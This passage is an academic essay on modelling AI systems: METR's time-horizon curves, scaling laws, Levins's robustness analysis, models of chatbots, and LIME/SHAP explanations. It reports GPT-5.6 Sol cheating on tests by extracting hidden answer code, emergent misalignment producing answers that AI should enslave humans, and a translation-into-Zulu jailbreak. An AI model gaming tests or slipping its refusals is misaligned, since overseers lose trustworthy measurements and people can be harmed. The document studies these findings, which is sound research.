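The whole curve follows from this. It gives a 63 per cent chance of success on a two-hour job, so the software company should let the system try. The chance is 95 per cent when (t/289)^β equals 1/19, which corresponds to a job of about two minutes.

A company that needed 95 per cent reliability shouldn't rely on that last number. Kwa and colleagues say they cannot measure such horizons confidently, because that would take a very large set of tasks with almost no scoring errors. Without those data, the answer depends on the shape of the curve. METR has tried alternatives, including a Weibull curve, which treats failure like death in a survival study, and a Cauchy curve, which allows more failures on very easy tasks. We can fit the original curve and these two exactly to the two published figures for Opus 4.5 and compare what they imply elsewhere.

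| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 95% horizon | Chance on a 24-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 28% |
| Weibull | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 22% |
| Cauchy | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.3 seconds | 26% |

### What METR found when it varied the assumptions

METR fits its curves to all the attempts rather than to two summary figures. In March it published an analysis of how much its choices mattered (METR 2026). One choice, a penalty on steep slopes that the fitting program applied until 3 March, was a mistake. It made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to about a fifth. The December figures for Opus 4.5 predate the correction, so the slope of 0.58 is probably a little low.

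A stranger problem is that the logistic curve can lower a system's headline score when the system improves. METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6, a later system, so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was better than its real performance, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve allows hardly any failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which then crosses 50 per cent at a longer task length. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon. The model therefore gives a distorted picture of ability, even if it predicts most results well.

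METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 varied across reasonable alternatives by a factor of about 1.5 at 50 per cent and 2 at 80 per cent. METR tested the alternatives by leaving out a family of similar tasks, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the results on the missing family. Giving every system the same slope produced the best predictions. Systems probably don't all lose reliability at the same rate, but estimating a separate slope for each one added more noise than information. Someone who held the output ideal would choose the shared slope simply because it predicts best.

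The difficulty scale is also an idealisation. METR estimates that a single person's time on a task is usually within a factor of three of the task's true length. By January the suite had grown to 228 tasks, but METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. The time also depends on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues tested AI systems on real problems from METR's code. Adding simple comments to ten files took an employee under five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half, and the systems failed at it in all 30 attempts. The failures are surprising if the task is rated by the employee's time, but it would be rated much harder by the contractor's.

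In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated from data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI systems. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their models predicted held-out tasks better than METR's approach with a shared slope, mainly for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, while the methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest systems.

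If repeated attempts by one system at one task were independent, like coin tosses, about 60 per cent of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The measured figure was 83 per cent. So a system that has failed a job once is more likely to fail it again than the software company would expect from the single curve.

All of these criticisms except the mistaken penalty concern the model's structure, but most of the flaws they identify also affect its predictions, so people who hold the output ideal can accept the criticisms. They would change the curve, test it on tasks left out of the fit, and keep whichever version predicts best, which is more or less what Nguyen and Fithian did.

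### What counts as success

Testing predictions is harder when people disagree about the result. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI system, cheating more often than any other public system it had tested with its standard setup. METR counts it as cheating when a system exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

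METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work), but left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

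The curve is the same in all three cases, and making it more accurate would not determine which number to use. The output ideal requires a model to match the target's output, but somebody first has to decide what counts as the output. The software company would count cheating as failure, because it wants working code. A security team might care more about how often the system accesses files it shouldn't, and would count the same attempts differently. In either case the testers have to look at how the system got its answer, which a record of passes and fails doesn't show.

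### Beyond the fitted range

The main weakness of models chosen for how well they predict is that people often need predictions about cases unlike those the models were fitted to. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published an influential scaling law in 2020, which implied that a company with ten times as much computation should make its network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Later work by Hoffmann and colleagues implied increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. GPT-3, Gopher and other large systems were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens each, in line with the earlier advice, and were too large for that amount of text.

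Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy partly to the size of Kaplan's networks, many of which had fewer than 100 million weights, and partly to the training schedule. Training programs usually make smaller changes to the weights towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less text look worse than it was. The correction came from more runs and a better fit, as the output ideal recommends, but the researchers had to know something about how the schedule affects the loss before they could design those runs.

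Such trouble is hard to detect from a good fit, because very different formulas can fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this effect after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. For example, there are 142,506 ways to choose five of 30 measurements to use for a prediction, and many of them may do nearly as well as the best. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) discusses this problem for scaling laws.

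*Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a rival on the same training runs. With a full set of runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was 0.77 inside the fitted range and 2.46 far outside it. The rival cut the error inside the range to 0.41 but did little better far outside it, at 2.32. When the researchers fitted both formulas to a sparser set of runs, the errors far outside the range were 9.82 for Chinchilla and 1.57 for the rival. Accuracy inside the range was therefore a poor guide to how much better the rival would do beyond it.

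Constants may also fail to carry over to a new kind of system. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the Chinchilla formula to networks that refine a whole passage in several steps instead of adding one token at a time. The exponents were similar, but the best allocation used 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as under Chinchilla's rule.

Forecasts of the time horizon have the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They projected that at that rate it would reach one working month by about mid-2029, but warned that growth might have sped up in 2024. In the nine months after the paper appeared, horizons would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 at the seven-month rate, but according to METR they grew about sixfold.

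The trend could just as well slow down. Suppose horizons follow a logistic curve that levels off at 1,000 hours. When the matching exponential reaches 10 hours, the logistic curve is at 9.9, a difference that no test METR can run would detect. By the time the exponential reaches 1,000 hours, the logistic curve is only at 500. Kwa and colleagues accept that they cannot predict from the fit whether or when growth will level off. Nguyen and Fithian add that even the relation between human time and difficulty may change for tasks longer than any in the suite.

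None of this shows that a model of the mechanism would do better. Nobody has yet used an account of a large language model's internal steps to forecast the loss of an untrained network more accurately than a scaling law, or to predict success on four-hour programming tasks more accurately than METR's curve. A critic who rejects these models for extrapolating badly has to offer something that extrapolates better. For most decisions about large systems today, it is sensible to follow the output ideal, provided that people test the model outside the range it was fitted to whenever they can. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) describes such a test that needed only one extra network, trained with more computation than any of the fitted runs.

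There are signs that theory can help, though. Yang, Hu and colleagues used their theory of wide networks to transfer training settings from a small network to a much larger one. The prediction succeeded well outside the tested range, but it was about how to train a network, not what the trained network would do.

Even a crude account of how a system gets its results can improve a forecast. If GPT-5.6 Sol passes a test by finding the hidden answer, a model that counts this as success may predict the system's results on similar tests very well. But it would overestimate how well the system will do at the software company, where there is no hidden answer. METR could tell the two situations apart without knowing the weights, because it had read what the system did.

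## The case for many models and for standards set by purpose

The software company needs two models of the AI system: METR's curve and an account of how the system passed its tests. Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that people who study complicated systems should expect to need several models, because no single model can have every quality they want.

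He began with the alternative, which he called the naive, brute-force approach. An ecologist could write down perhaps 100 equations to capture every complication in how a group of species live and evolve, and then try to measure the hundreds of quantities in them. Some of those measurements would take a lifetime each, and the computers of 1966 could not have solved the equations. Any solution would also have been a formula too long to mean anything to ecologists. Researchers who have a neural network's weights already know the values of its parameters and can compute its outputs, but the full calculation is still too long for them to understand.

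Ecologists therefore simplify. Levins said they want models that are general, realistic and precise, but cannot maximise all three at once. Fishery biologists give up generality. They measure what matters to one species over a short period and make exact predictions about that species. Physicists who move into ecology tend to give up realism. They write equations for any predator and any prey, leave out time lags and crowding, and hope the errors will cancel. Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur preferred to give up precision. They assumed only that one quantity rises or falls with another, and predicted only that something would be greater in, say, a patchy environment than in a uniform one.

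### What trades off against what

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that these terms were unclear and supplied their own definitions. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, quotes them. One model is more general than another if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it takes account of more of the variables known to have an effect. By these definitions, a modeller can sometimes gain in both respects at once. Orzack and Sober's example starts with the exponential law of population growth and adds a term for crowding:

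dN/dt = rN

dN/dt = rN + αN²

N is the size of the population and r is its growth rate. The longer equation covers every population the shorter one does, because α can be zero, and it also covers crowded populations.

Levins replied that he had only denied that anyone could maximise all three qualities together. A modeller can usually improve a poor model in every respect, but as the model gets better, improving it in one respect increasingly makes it worse in another. He also denied that zero is just one more value of α. If r is 0.1 and α is −0.0001, the population levels off at 1,000, but if α is zero, it grows for ever. A biologist who adds the term has to find out whether crowding matters in each population.

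Jay Odenbaugh defended Levins in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2003), arguing that Levins's thesis was about what people can do when they build models, and not just about the formal properties of equations. On this reading, a longer equation is no improvement if nobody can measure its parameters or solve it.

John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg distinguished several kinds of trade-off in *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building* (2009). In a strict trade-off, any gain in one quality reduces the other. In an increase trade-off, the two cannot rise together, though one may rise while the other stays the same. In a Levins trade-off, both can rise together up to a point, but they cannot both reach their maximum.

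Precision trades off strictly against generality over possible targets. If a biologist narrows a model's growth rate from "between 0.1 and 0.5" to "between 0.2 and 0.3", the change always excludes some possible populations, but it need not exclude any real ones, because every existing population might fall within the narrower range. Precision and generality over actual targets are therefore subject only to an increase trade-off. In practice, narrowing usually does reduce generality over actual targets. Elliott-Graves describes how Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted the same S-shaped growth curve to the human populations of New York, New Jersey and Connecticut and to laboratory fruit flies, but with New York's numbers filled in, the curve described only New York.

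The same trade-off appears in networks that learn to add. The claim that they place numbers on circles is true of many networks, but the claim that they use the same five frequencies as the network Nanda's team studied is true of few others. This trade-off follows from the content of the two claims, so faster computers cannot remove it, though they can ease the trade-offs Odenbaugh has in mind, which come from limits on people's time and attention.

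### When false models agree

A result from a false model may depend on a simplification that is not true of the target, so anyone who uses several such models needs to know which results to believe. Levins proposed studying the same problem with models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He called a result a robust theorem if all the models led to something similar, and he summed up the method as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

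His main example is the claim that species in an unpredictable environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. Suppose wet and dry years are equally common. A specialist plant doubles its numbers in a wet year and halves them in a dry one, while a generalist multiplies by 1.1 in either. After one year of each kind, the specialist is back to its original numbers and the generalist has grown by 21 per cent. A varied but predictable environment can instead favour specialists. If half the ground were wet and half dry every year, and both plants' seeds fell evenly across it, the specialist would multiply by 1.25 on average and outgrow the generalist.

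Levins's first model compares types of organism in roughly this way. In the second, conditions vary continuously and a species has a fixed total of fitness to spread across them. The third includes a gene with two forms that follows the rules of inheritance. All three models support the claim about uncertainty.

Orzack and Sober saw no reason to believe a result just because several false models imply it. In *Robustness Analysis*, Weisberg (2005) presents their argument that agreement among models guarantees a true result only if at least one of the models is true, and that theorists need robustness analysis precisely when all of them are false. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, quotes their complaint that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition".

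An example in Levins's article supports them. A standard equation for population growth implies that species which reproduce faster have smaller average populations, and Egbert Leigh derived the same result from a different model with many predators and prey. Levins did not trust the result. The two models agreed because, in both, the same number sets how fast a population grows and how fast it crashes when it becomes too large. Real species need not behave like that, and adding one term for outside predation can reverse the result.

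In his reply, Levins divided each model into a core, C, that all the models share, and a part, V, that varies. If C and V₁ together imply a result R, C and V₂ also imply it, and so on through every admissible alternative, then C alone implies R. C has to be true, and the alternatives have to cover the possibilities, or at least a wide range of them, but none of the complete models has to be true. Scientists use observation to choose the core and to test the result.

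Weisberg illustrates this with models of predators and prey. The simplest, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra devised independently, is

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

V is now the number of prey and P the number of predators. Prey multiply at the rate r and predators die at the rate m. a measures how easily predators catch prey, and b is the number of new predators that each captured prey supports. Over time, the prey average m/(ab) and the predators r/a. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so it increases the average number of prey and reduces the average number of predators. Biologists call this the Volterra principle.

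One obvious fault of the simplest model is that the prey have unlimited food. Weisberg adds a limit on food, then a limit on how much each predator can eat. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, let r be 1, m 0.5, a 0.01 and b 0.1, and suppose the pesticide lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7. Where a model includes these limits, the food supports at most 2,000 prey and each predator eats at most 20 prey a year.

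| Model | Prey without and with pesticide | Predators without and with pesticide |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 500, 700 | 100, 80 |
| With limited food | 500, 700 | 75, 52 |
| With limited food and appetite | 575, 862 | 82, 56 |

The simplest model also implies that both populations rise and fall forever, but that result disappears when the model includes a limit on food. The pesticide's effect remains in all three models.

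Weisberg states the robust theorem as a conditional. Other things being equal, if the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey, then a general pesticide will increase the prey and reduce the predators. He thinks our confidence in the theorem comes from the past success of such equations in representing populations, which he calls low-level confirmation. He does not think agreement among models confirms it. To apply the theorem to real animals, we still have to show that its condition holds and nothing else interferes. Volterra had some evidence of this kind. He wanted to explain why sharks and other predators made up more of the catch at Adriatic ports during the First World War, when people fished less.

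Weisberg concedes much of what Orzack and Sober wanted, since on his account agreement among models does not replace data. Agreement is still useful, though. Someone who saw only the simplest model could suspect that the pesticide result came from giving the prey unlimited food, and the second model removes that suspicion. Plutynski, in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, calls robustness analysis a tool for, "if not confirmation, then something near enough". That seems right when there is independent evidence for the core and the models differ in the assumptions that people doubt.

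### Adequate for a stated purpose

If no model can have every good quality, we need a way to decide which qualities a given model should have. Wendy Parker proposed in *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020) that we should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a stated purpose rather than by how accurately it represents its target overall. Adequacy depends on the target, but also on who uses the model, how and in what circumstances. For example, a forecast of tonight's frost that is accurate to a tenth of a degree is no use to a farmer if the computer takes two days to produce it.

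A model can therefore be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another. The additive model of the loan scorer is good enough to predict the bank's decisions but not to tell applicants how much their savings will help. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, reason similarly about a case in which a trained network is the model and human language is the target. Some linguists dismiss such networks because the networks learn from thousands of times more words than a child hears. Others think the networks could replace theories of grammar because they predict people's judgements about sentences so well. Suzuki and Sugawara argue that both sides treat explanation as all or nothing. A network that learns a grammatical pattern without built-in rules is evidence against the claim that such learning is impossible. The network can explain how people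 handle language only if its internal workings also correspond to the brain's at some suitable level of description.

Parker's standard lets people choose the purpose, but whether a model serves that purpose is a matter of fact. The standard may look too easy to satisfy, because a modeller can choose a purpose to suit the model. Doing so doesn't make the model adequate for any other purpose. A stopped clock whose hands point to twelve is adequate for telling the time at noon, but not at three.

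Standards set by purpose are harder to apply when a researcher runs the tests first and names the purpose afterwards. Suppose a worthless model has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test for any one purpose by luck. If the researcher tries 20 unrelated purposes, the chance that it passes at least one test is 64 per cent. A paper that reports only the success will be accurate but misleading. The researcher can avoid this by stating the purpose, the range of cases and the acceptable error beforehand, or by repeating the successful test on new cases. Letting the people who will rely on the model choose the purpose also helps. The purpose has to be specific enough for a model to fail, and hardly any model would fail at "giving insight into the network".

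With these precautions, the objection is no longer a reason to reject Parker's view. But it does show that calling a model "adequate for purpose" is only a weak recommendation unless we know who chose the purpose and when.

### Three models of a chatbot

A chatbot's network first learns to predict text and then, through further training, to behave like a helpful assistant. Researchers have modelled the result as a text predictor, as a role-player and as an agent with preferences.

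| Model | What it includes | What it falsifies |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | How common the task, the question and the answer are in ordinary text | Treats the system as if it still only predicted text, although later training rewards good answers |
| Character | A character's traits, and what the training examples imply about them | Treats the output as the work of one coherent person |
| Agent | A value for each outcome and a spread around it | Treats every answer as a choice based on the same fixed values, however someone words the question |

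Thomas McCoy and colleagues used the predictor model in *Embers of Autoregression* (2024). They reasoned that a system trained to predict text would make more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely sequence of words, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had to decode messages in a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51 per cent correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one.

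McCoy and colleagues repeated several of the tests on o1, a later and much more capable system that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It made far fewer mistakes, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letters of words. But it still did better, and used less reasoning, when the answer was likely. Further training therefore reduced the weakness expected from the predictor model but did not remove it.

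Researchers at Anthropic set out the character model in 2026 under the name "persona selection model". They propose that a network learns to imitate many characters while learning to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. This helps explain a surprising result from Jan Betley and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley's team trained GPT-4o, another OpenAI system, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security holes without warning them. The trained system then gave malicious answers, some saying that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

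In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The code was the same, but the malicious answers almost disappeared. The character model explains the difference by what the code implies about its author. Someone who secretly sabotages a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways, but helping a teacher with a class doesn't suggest malice.

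This explanation came after the result, so it is less impressive than a prediction, but it has some support from inside the network. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers reported finding a pattern of activations in GPT-4o associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern produced malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed them.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used the agent model in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked language systems which of two outcomes they would prefer, for many pairs of outcomes, and represented the value of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. The probability that a system chooses x over y is then

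Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If three outcomes have means of 1, 0.2 and −0.6, and each has a spread of 0.5, the system should choose the best over the middle one 87 per cent of the time, the middle over the worst 87 per cent of the time, and the best over the worst 99 per cent of the time. The model therefore makes predictions about pairs that nobody has tested. Mazeika's team found that it fitted more capable systems better. Those systems also seldom preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, which would happen with a quarter of all triples if the answers were random.

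Critics doubt that the answers reveal preferences. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that language systems' answers to survey questions about cultural values changed with how the researchers presented the questions. A forced choice also gives a system no direct way to report indifference, and a system's stated choice may differ from what it does in a real task. Consistency does not single out the agent model either, because a network that imitated a person with settled values would also give consistent answers.

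GPT-4's result on the cipher favours the predictor model, because an expert character, or an agent that wants to get the answer right, has no reason to decode likely sentences better than unlikely ones. The insecure-code result favours the character model. If all that matters is how common pieces of text are, it is hard to see why the reason for a code request should affect answers about enslaving humans. The agent model gives no prediction about this result without an account of how training changes preferences.

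To compare the character and agent models, a researcher could ask a system to play a ruthless banker and then a nurse, and to choose between the same outcomes in each role. If the preferences belong to the character, they should change with it. But an agent with its own preferences could also change its answers to suit the role, so the researcher would have to give the system tasks in which its choices have consequences and see whether the same ranking of outcomes guides what it does in both roles.

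A defender of the predictor model could reconcile it with the insecure-code result by adding inferences about who wrote the text. This addition would be like Orzack and Sober's extra term, because the enlarged model would contain the character model. The enlarged model would fit both results, but only because its defender knew them before deciding what to add.

It seems better to treat the two as what Levins called nested models, in which one explains something the other takes for granted. The predictor model helps explain why a network can imitate so many characters, and the character model starts from one character and predicts what the system will do. A character is a "sufficient parameter", Levins's term for a summary that contains most of the important information at its own level. Many different sets of weights could produce the same character, so knowing the character isn't enough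 to work out the weights.

Which model to use depends on the purpose, as Parker would expect. An engineer choosing training examples should consult the character model, because it gives a reason to check what each example implies about the assistant. Someone who wants to know which of the assistant's calculations to double-check will learn more from the predictor model.

The three models often agree. All of them predict that a chatbot will refuse to help someone poison a neighbour. Refusals are the usual reply to such requests in its later training, a decent character would refuse, and so would an agent that preferred people to stay alive. Such agreement is stronger evidence when the models tend to be wrong about different cases. Suppose that each model is right about 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. A unanimous prediction is then right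 about 93 per cent of the time if the models' errors are independent, but only 70 per cent of the time if they always make the same errors.

The models are far from independent on refusals. Researchers knew that chatbots refuse such requests when they proposed these models, and would hardly have kept a model that implied otherwise. The models also share no equations from which anyone could derive the refusal, as Weisberg could derive the effect of the pesticide. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about less familiar requests. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4 would answer many harmful requests it refused in English after translation into languages such as Zulu. The predictor model gives some reason to expect this, because Zulu refusals must have been rare in the training text. But a decent character or an agent that cared about human life would have refused in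 any language it understood.

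## When a false model explains and when it deceives

A bank that refuses someone a loan may give a short list of reasons, such as high debt, that comes from a surrogate model. The people who built the surrogate know that the bank's network works differently. Critics think the applicant has received a plausible story instead of an explanation. Defenders reply that physicists explain gases with a model in which molecules never collide, and nobody calls that a deception. Both sides have argued mostly about a method called LIME.

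### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to explain one decision at a time. It needs only a system's outputs, so it works on any system that people can run. To explain why a filter classed an email as spam, LIME goes through five steps:

1. It lists parts of the input that a person can recognise, in this case the words. For a photograph it uses patches of similar pixels.
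2. It makes many altered copies of the email, each with some words deleted at random.
3. It runs the filter on every copy and records the probability of spam.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a linear model to the weighted results, in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and only a few words may appear.

The words in the fitted model, with their amounts, are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the model g that minimises

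L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))².

Here f is the filter, z is an altered copy, and π(z) is the weight of that copy. L is therefore the error of g near the original email. Ω penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues make Ω infinite for any model that uses more than a chosen number of words.

The formula combines a fidelity rule, L, with an inclusion rule, Ω. The inclusion rule limits how many words the model may contain, and the fidelity rule then determines which ones. The fidelity rule applies only to the output, so the formula does not require the filter to add up words as the linear model does.

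An invented spam filter shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose an email contains the words "urgent", "free" and "prize". The filter starts with a spam probability of 0.1, adds 0.2 if the email contains "urgent", and adds a single 0.6 if it contains "free", "prize" or both. This email scores 0.9, so the filter blocks it, as it does anything above 0.5. Keeping or deleting each of the three words gives only eight versions of the email, so we can use them all instead of a random sample. Suppose that each deleted word multiplies a version's weight by the same factor.

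| Factor for each deleted word | "urgent" | "free" | "prize" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all copies count equally) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Deleting only "free" or only "prize" doesn't change the score, because the other word is still there. Deleting both lowers the score by 0.6, but with a factor of 0.1, the copies that lack both words hardly count.

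An explanation limited to one word will be "free" or "prize" with the first set of weights and "urgent" with the last. "Urgent" is a bad explanation of why the filter blocked the email, because without that word the email would still score 0.7 and the filter would still block it. Yet the one-word model matches the filter's verdict on 99 per cent of the copies by weight.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist, and suggest measuring the linear model's error on the altered copies and showing it to the user. In this example, that measurement would reassure the user about a misleading answer. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that random sampling is another source of error.

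Still, LIME can find real faults. One of its first tests used a program that sorted online messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The linear model did not accurately describe the program's calculation, but users could learn from it that the program would fail outside this data set.

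SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is the other leading method of this kind. It uses a formula from cooperative game theory to divide an output among the features of the input. For the email, one way to do this is to add the three words in every possible order and average what each word contributes. "Free" adds 0.6 when it comes before "prize" and nothing when it comes after, so it gets 0.3. "Prize" also gets 0.3, and "urgent" gets 0.2. The shares add up to 0.8, the difference between the email's score and that of an email with none of the words.

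### The charge of rationalisation

A black box is a system that is secret or too complicated for people to follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation of a black box "must be wrong", because if it matched the system perfectly, people could use it instead of the system. She adds that an explanation which agrees with the system 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so nobody can trust it. This last step is too quick, because anyone who can run both the explanation and the system can check whether they agree in the case at hand.

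Rudin's more serious objection is that a surrogate can give the right output for the wrong reason. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to them, and claimed that the tool depended on race. She replies that COMPAS may depend only on things like age and criminal record, which are correlated with race. A surrogate that used race could then predict the scores fairly well even if COMPAS did not use it. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

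This example is weaker evidence against LIME than it first seems. ProPublica could only observe the scores COMPAS gave to real defendants, whereas LIME works by running the system on invented ones. Someone who could run COMPAS could change a defendant's race and keep age and record the same. If the score never changed, LIME would give race a contribution of zero. The drawback is that some of the invented defendants may resemble no real person.

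Rudin also objects that many explanations leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of a photograph that most affect a network's output, but it doesn't show how the network uses those parts. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) make a similar case about medicine in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*. They say such explanations give users "ersatz understanding", because the reasons given need not be the system's actual reasons. They contrast this with an interpretable system, in which the function that produces the output is also the explanation. They advise against requiring explanations of black-box medical devices, since at present these would have to come from surrogates.

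The philosopher Will Fleisher put the objection into premises in 2022:

1. The surrogate does not compute the same function as the original system.
2. The surrogate is imperfectly faithful, meaning that it sometimes gives a different output.
3. A surrogate of which both things are true probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore, surrogates do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

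The conclusion is milder than the charge of ersatz understanding. Fleisher chose it because it is easier to defend and would be damaging enough if true. He accepts the first two premises and rejects the third.

### Understanding through falsehood

Fleisher rejects the third premise because it would also rule out much of science. The ideal gas law rests on false assumptions and is not exact, yet students who learn it understand gases better than they did before. Most philosophers who write about understanding agree that false models can provide it, although they disagree about how.

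He draws mainly on Angela Potochnik and Catherine Elgin. Potochnik holds that the world contains far more causal patterns than anyone can follow at once. A causal pattern is a regularity, often with exceptions, in how one thing changes when someone intervenes on another. Scientists isolate the pattern they care about by misrepresenting the rest, including factors that make a difference. This goes further than Strevens, who allows a model to distort only what makes no difference. Elgin calls useful idealisations "felicitous falsehoods". They need only be true enough, and how true depends on the context.

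One of Potochnik's examples concerns vampire bats, which have to feed every night. A bat that has fed often regurgitates blood for one that has not. In 1984 Gerald Wilkinson explained this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any one round but both do better in the long run if they keep helping each other. The model's bats, like the animals in the Hawk-Dove game, belong to an infinite, asexual population. Chance and sexual inheritance affect real bats, but Potochnik thinks the benefit of returning favours is visible in the model because it leaves them out.

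Fleisher then gives three features that help distinguish an idealisation from a mere distortion. The first is simplification, which makes the model easy enough to understand. The second is flagging, in which the modeller gives a factor an obviously false value, often zero, to signal that it doesn't matter. The third is a focus on one causal pattern at the expense of others. LIME has all three. It uses a simple linear model and sets the contribution of most features to zero. It also focuses on inputs close to the original, which suits a loan applicant who can increase their income a little but cannot change everything about their finances.

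These features are not enough to identify a good explanation. The one-word explanation "urgent" is simple, sets the contributions of "free" and "prize" to zero, and focuses on small changes to the email, but it gives the wrong reason for the block. Fleisher partly anticipates this problem, saying that a crude falsehood can be simple too and that the features count as evidence only when the model also succeeds in other ways, such as predicting well. Judging an explanation then depends mostly on those other tests.

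Flagging is the least convincing of the three. A physicist who sets collisions to zero can use a fuller calculation to check that collisions hardly affect the pressure. When LIME gives a word a contribution of zero, the zero comes from the same fit that the user wants to check. A greyed-out patch of a photograph looks the same whether the network ignored it or LIME made a mistake.

Fleisher does show that the third premise is false as a general claim. The explanation of the message-sorting program satisfied both of the premise's conditions, and users still learned from it which words the program depended on. He claims only that such successes are possible in principle, and concedes that they may be rare at present.

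### From aiming to achieving

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, objects that Fleisher shows what these methods aim to do but not that they succeed. She compares the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution from the Dutch health institute, RIVM. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms spread much further. It therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed the assumption. Both models contain deliberate falsehoods that make the calculation easier, so the presence of such falsehoods doesn't distinguish the good model from the bad one.

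Sullivan proposes evaluating an explanation method in stages, and an idealisation can fail at any of them. The evaluator first asks what purpose the explanation serves. A loan applicant may want to know why the bank refused them, or what to do to get a loan next time. If the bank refused mainly because of race, advice on paying off debts might still be good, but it would hide the reason. Ribeiro and colleagues said their purpose was to establish trust, which she finds ambiguous. Patients often trust a doctor without understanding the diagnosis, while other people trust a decision only when they understand the reasons for it.

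The evaluator then identifies the idealisation practice and asks what justifies it. Sullivan assumes for the sake of argument that LIME and SHAP are minimalist idealisations in Strevens's sense, since they are supposed to pick out the factors that make the difference. The evaluator has to turn the ideals of that practice into rules that a method can pass or fail. Finally, the evaluator looks at what the user sees. Physicists know where the gas law is false, but most loan applicants would not know where a surrogate is false. A company could also choose whichever explanation makes its system look fair, which is known as fairwashing.

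For the rules, Sullivan considers three tests. Let b be the black box and e the surrogate.

- **Map** requires e(x) = b(x) for every input x.
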